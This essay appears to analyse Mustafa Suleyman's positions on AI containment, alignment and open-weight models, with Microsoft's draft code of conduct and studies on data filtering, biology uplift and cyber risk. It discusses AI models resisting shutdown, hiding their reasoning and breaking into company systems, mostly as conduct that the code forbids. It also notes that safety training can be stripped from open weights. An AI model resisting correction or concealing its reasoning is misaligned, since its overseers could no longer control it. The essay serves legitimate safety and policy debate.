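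Suleyman also admitted in the essay that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, had a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He called containment and alignment the urgent challenge of the century. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but also announced that he wanted his team to be the best place in the world to build AI. In *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), published the same day, he gave the team the mission of building "the safest, most capable systems". He didn't say whether safety or capability would take priority if they conflicted, although the essay put avoiding harm before acceleration.

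### Containing the system

In the essay, Suleyman used "contain" to mean "secure and control", and "align" to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them. Containment now meant control over a particular AI system, whereas in *The Coming Wave* it had meant society's power over a technology. Some of the older meaning remained, because he added that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that "crazy garage tinkerers" would remain a problem even then.

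In January 2026 Suleyman argued that containment must come before alignment, since people cannot steer something they cannot control. This order makes sense if nobody can yet verify a model's goals. Cutting off a model's internet access or limiting what it can spend gives some protection even if its training has gone wrong. Relying on these limits alone would be risky, because a single configuration error could remove them and leave only the model's own judgement.

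Containment in the newer sense is easier to pursue, because a company can contain its own system without anyone's permission, while containing a technology requires the cooperation of governments and rivals. But it would solve only part of the original problem. Even perfect control over Microsoft's own models would not stop another group from building or obtaining an uncontrolled one, which was the main concern in the book.

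Microsoft turned these ideas into rules in September 2026, when it released a draft code of conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the company had worked on the draft for five to six months and that Suleyman compared it to a constitution. Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. They must also count any violation of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop them from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Revell (2026) writes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond.

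The code also forbids models to hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Three years earlier, Suleyman was uneasy about describing AI as deceptive. He may still dislike the word, but the ban covers much the same behaviour, which developers need to catch whether or not a model has anything like human intentions.

By Suleyman's definitions, these rules have more to do with alignment than containment. A rule against resisting shutdown works only if training has made the model follow it, while a switch that cuts the power works either way, as long as the model can't get at it. The rule about violations would clearly apply to an agent that broke into a real company's systems to finish a task, but a model that misjudges where it is might not realize it is breaking a rule.

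Meanwhile, Microsoft advertises MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a "lightweight, agentic model" for programmers, on the same website where it publishes the draft as its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. This doesn't break the 2023 promise, because a coding assistant is much less autonomous than a system that sets its own goals. But it is a big change for Suleyman, who had kept Pi from writing code at all.

### "We should not build it"

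Suleyman's firmest statement was that "if we can't align it we should not build it". He said this in an interview with Axios, which The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported on 1 December. International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) presents this as a call for companies to stop developing models they can't align or control. It goes further than his promise to Wiblin, which covered two capabilities at one company.

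The statement seems to rule out general, self-improving superintelligence for now, since he had written in his essay that nobody knew how to make it safe. It leaves room for the humanist version only if the limits on that version make alignment easier. A developer can also nearly always say that it hasn't aligned a model *yet*, so the condition may never stop anyone without an agreed test and someone outside the company to apply it.

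There may be little time to devise one. On 7 December Suleyman predicted that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, notes that this was slightly more cautious than Suleyman's February forecast that AI would fully automate most computer work within 12 to 18 months. Both forecasts concern performance at work, not escape from control, so they don't directly replace the estimate of a decade he gave Wiblin. But he expected these systems to be "incredible planners" and decision-makers, and for that reason called safety, alignment and containment the only thing that matters.

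Suleyman said that training runs with 1,000 times today's compute were already on the way. In 2023 he had made a similar forecast and told Wiblin that the next runs were not dangerous in themselves.

Suleyman still objects to anthropomorphism, now partly because he worries about control. He told Lichtenberg's colleague Jeremy Kahn that AI can't suffer because it has no biological pain network. He criticised Anthropic for studying the possible welfare of its models and for discussing whether the company might need Claude's agreement to the work Claude does. He argued that a model that consulted its own feelings before acting would be much harder for people to control. That claim is about how models behave, so its truth doesn't depend on whether they can suffer.

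Suleyman said Microsoft was "deliberately" staying behind the frontier, by an estimated two or three months, because being at the very front costs so much. He had been sceptical in 2023 when Wiblin described Anthropic as holding back in a similar way. A company that follows at that distance can learn from its rivals' accidents, but it has only a few months to act on what it learns.

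## Should the weights of frontier models be published?

In his other defence of Inflection, the one closest to his book, Suleyman told Wiblin that the main threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", not the existence of powerful models. On this view, who can get hold of a frontier model matters more than who trains it, and publishing the weights makes it available to everyone.

Once a model's weights are public, people copy them and nobody can recall the copies. This does little harm while models are weak, but Suleyman was thinking of models 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. He expected people to judge such models by what they could do rather than what they could say, for instance by how well they used other software or persuaded humans. If everyone had one, individuals would begin to have the power of organisations or even states, so he thought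 it naive to keep publishing the weights of every new generation.

Suleyman expected the industry to train models 1,000 times larger within three years, and open models to follow two or three years behind. Together, these forecasts imply that everyone would have something like state power by 2028 or 2029, much sooner than the 2043 date implied by his phrase "naive open source – in 20 years' time".

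Given this argument, Suleyman could call for containment while training large models himself. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, refuse requests, fix faults and withdraw the model. Inflection didn't even sell other developers access to its model. A bigger Pi would have added another powerful model without giving more people control of one.

But Suleyman also said that centralised power was an "equally bad" threat, because those who hold it may misuse it or become authoritarian. If so, keeping weights closed replaces one danger with another unless somebody supervises the companies. He spent years trying to set up such supervision at DeepMind, and said he had failed. The narrow path in his book is supposed to avoid both dangers, but in the interview he said much more about restricting open models than about who would restrain the owners of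 closed ones.

### Does paid access spread power too?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a company can keep its weights secret and still distribute much of a model's power by selling access to it. Suleyman's own comparison with social media supports this. He said that it had given anybody the reach of a 1990s newspaper, with good and bad results. Twitter and Instagram did this without having to publish their code.

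A company selling access to a model can still ban a user, as Twitter could, but anyone with the published weights can modify the model and run it unmonitored. This difference matters a great deal if the worry is a terrorist, but much less if it is upheaval from millions of people using AI legally. Suleyman's defence of closed training is therefore strongest when the concern is deliberate misuse. It also depends on the company preventing theft of the weights, and Wang and colleagues gave Inflection no points for that.

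### The case for open weights

Open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and pay less. A provider also can't change or shut down the model they use. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recognises these benefits but also calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and argues for balancing the benefits against the risk.

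Researchers also want weights because they can't look inside a model they can only reach through a company's website. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits open models with much of the progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Suleyman partly agreed, saying that open source had been "the engine of progress" and that letting people play with open models was the easiest way to persuade them that AI mattered.

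Defenders can benefit from open weights as well. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI in July 2026, describes a cyberattack that users of a closed model had launched by accident. Guardrails prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, but an open model did help. The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff are testing a new model.

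The political argument is probably the hardest for Suleyman to answer, since he agrees with its premise. If a few companies own the only powerful models, everyone else depends on their prices, their rules and their good behaviour. Open weights give governments, universities and small firms an alternative. But companies that own the chips still have an advantage, because a person with a laptop can't run a very large model at the scale a cloud company can.

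The Forum post also gives a reason for caution. Its author fears that attack will outpace defence in the long term, because engineers can strengthen infrastructure but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. The author worries less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, whereas Suleyman had in mind proliferation to lone individuals.

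### Where Suleyman and Wiblin agreed

The open model under discussion in 2023 was Meta's Llama 2. Suleyman didn't think it had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and said it was good that such models were available. He asked what new risk a model added when the same information was already on the web. Wiblin agreed that the models of the day would mostly be a nuisance, for example by helping scammers. But he worried about the precedent, because in 10 or 15 years a model might significantly help someone design a bioweapon. He therefore wanted to start putting some restrictions on open publication before then, and Suleyman called this "totally correct".

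Suleyman admitted this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He had raised a lot of money to build a closed model, so restrictions on free competitors would reinforce his success. He understood why the open-source community was angry and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he didn't run an AI company and thought Suleyman was right.

Wiblin's support helps a little, because it shows that someone without a company to protect can reach the same conclusion. It doesn't make Suleyman's factual claims more reliable, since Wiblin mostly got those from him. Suleyman's own opinions help his case more, because not all of them suited his business. He defended the release of Llama 2 and was more optimistic than Wiblin about making open models safe. People on the other side have interests too. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia,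 which has promoted open models, benefits when many customers train and run AI and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

### How far behind are open models?

Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least the next five years. If he had been right, society would have had years to study each new capability before everyone could download a model that had it.

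Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so the forecast failed within about a year.

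Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. On Epoch AI's own general index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry from October 2026, compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

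The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger, but none of these estimates comes close to two years.

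Suleyman says Microsoft also deliberately stays about three months behind the frontier. Its best models may therefore not be much stronger than a model anyone can download, which makes it harder to treat closed training and proliferation as separate issues.

Suleyman himself had noticed that capability spreads partly because models get smaller. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and by 2023 developers were getting similar performance from models about a hundredth of that size, which are much cheaper to run. So even if every leading laboratory kept its weights secret, other groups would eventually build something similar, and a ban on publication would mainly delay them.

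### Removing dangerous knowledge

Wiblin said that anyone with the weights could trivially remove a model's safety training. Suleyman disagreed, and Wiblin conceded that it would take some technical skill. He conceded this too readily, because later research has generally found that safety training doesn't last once other people can modify a model.

Suleyman's second and better idea was to keep dangerous material out of the training data. He thought the missing abilities would then be hard to restore, even in an open model, though he wasn't completely sure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Some were trained on all the data, and others only on what was left after a filter removed material on biology with possible military or terrorist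 uses.

The filter first looked for terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version, the researchers threw out every document it flagged, which came to about 8% of the main training set. In a less strict version, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about relatively harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

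This is good evidence for Suleyman's claim that removing knowledge beforehand works much better than leaving it in. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker, though good data might be hard to obtain. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The models were small, handled only text and weren't competitive with other open models of their size. Filtering also may not work as well against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

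### Help with biological weapons

Suleyman said it was "for sure true" that AI lowered the barrier to making a dangerous compound or pathogen, because it could coach a person through problems in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

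Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants with AI got further through most of the steps, and the researchers estimated that it made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

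The comparison fits Suleyman's question about Llama 2 because it measures what AI adds to information already on the web. For novices using the models of mid-2025, AI seems to add little. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that one of those models, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and didn't test whether anyone could obtain materials or complete a whole project. They also didn't test trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The models they used are now more than a year old. Open models trail the frontier by months, so the best of them have almost certainly overtaken those models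 on general ability. Nobody can switch open models off if a later trial has a worse result.

### Hacking with open models

In 2023, Wiblin was worried about bioweapons and models 10 or 15 years away. Events have moved faster in cybersecurity. In April 2026, he said on his podcast that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software.

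Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, disputes the warning. In an earlier post, he had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, and that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos had leaked. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October 2026. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

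A month or two without a visible catastrophe is weak evidence, because attackers need time to prepare and victims may not notice a theft. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could already do serious offensive work at low cost. Still, Wiblin made a strong prediction, and so far the damage looks more like an expensive period of repairs than a disaster.

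Lambert and Suleyman both rely on the delay between closed and open models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" because it lets people see what is coming while a useful open ecosystem survives. The latest estimates of the delay in cybersecurity are 6 months or less.

### Catching the rain

Someone had told Suleyman that restricting open models was like trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "absolutely spot on" and insisted only that people needed to discuss the issue. That is a weak position for someone who says in his own book that containment must be possible.

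The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier. A restriction would have to bind perhaps a dozen developers rather than millions of users. But those developers operate under different governments. An American ban would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo, while everyone could still download the stronger Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any effective limit would need China's agreement.

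Wiblin asked whether national security officials would want to restrict open models to avoid handing strategic technology to other countries. Suleyman thought it "quite likely". Instead, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly to gain influence abroad. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model above its compute threshold does.

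In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that governments no longer think they can keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious people. Suleyman's November 2025 remark about garage tinkerers suggests he was still worried about that kind of spread.

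Open developers differ in how much care they take. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Moonshot was more cautious with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own service in October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the company also measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publication. This is close to the preparation that Suleyman and Wiblin wanted, but it was voluntary, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo it.
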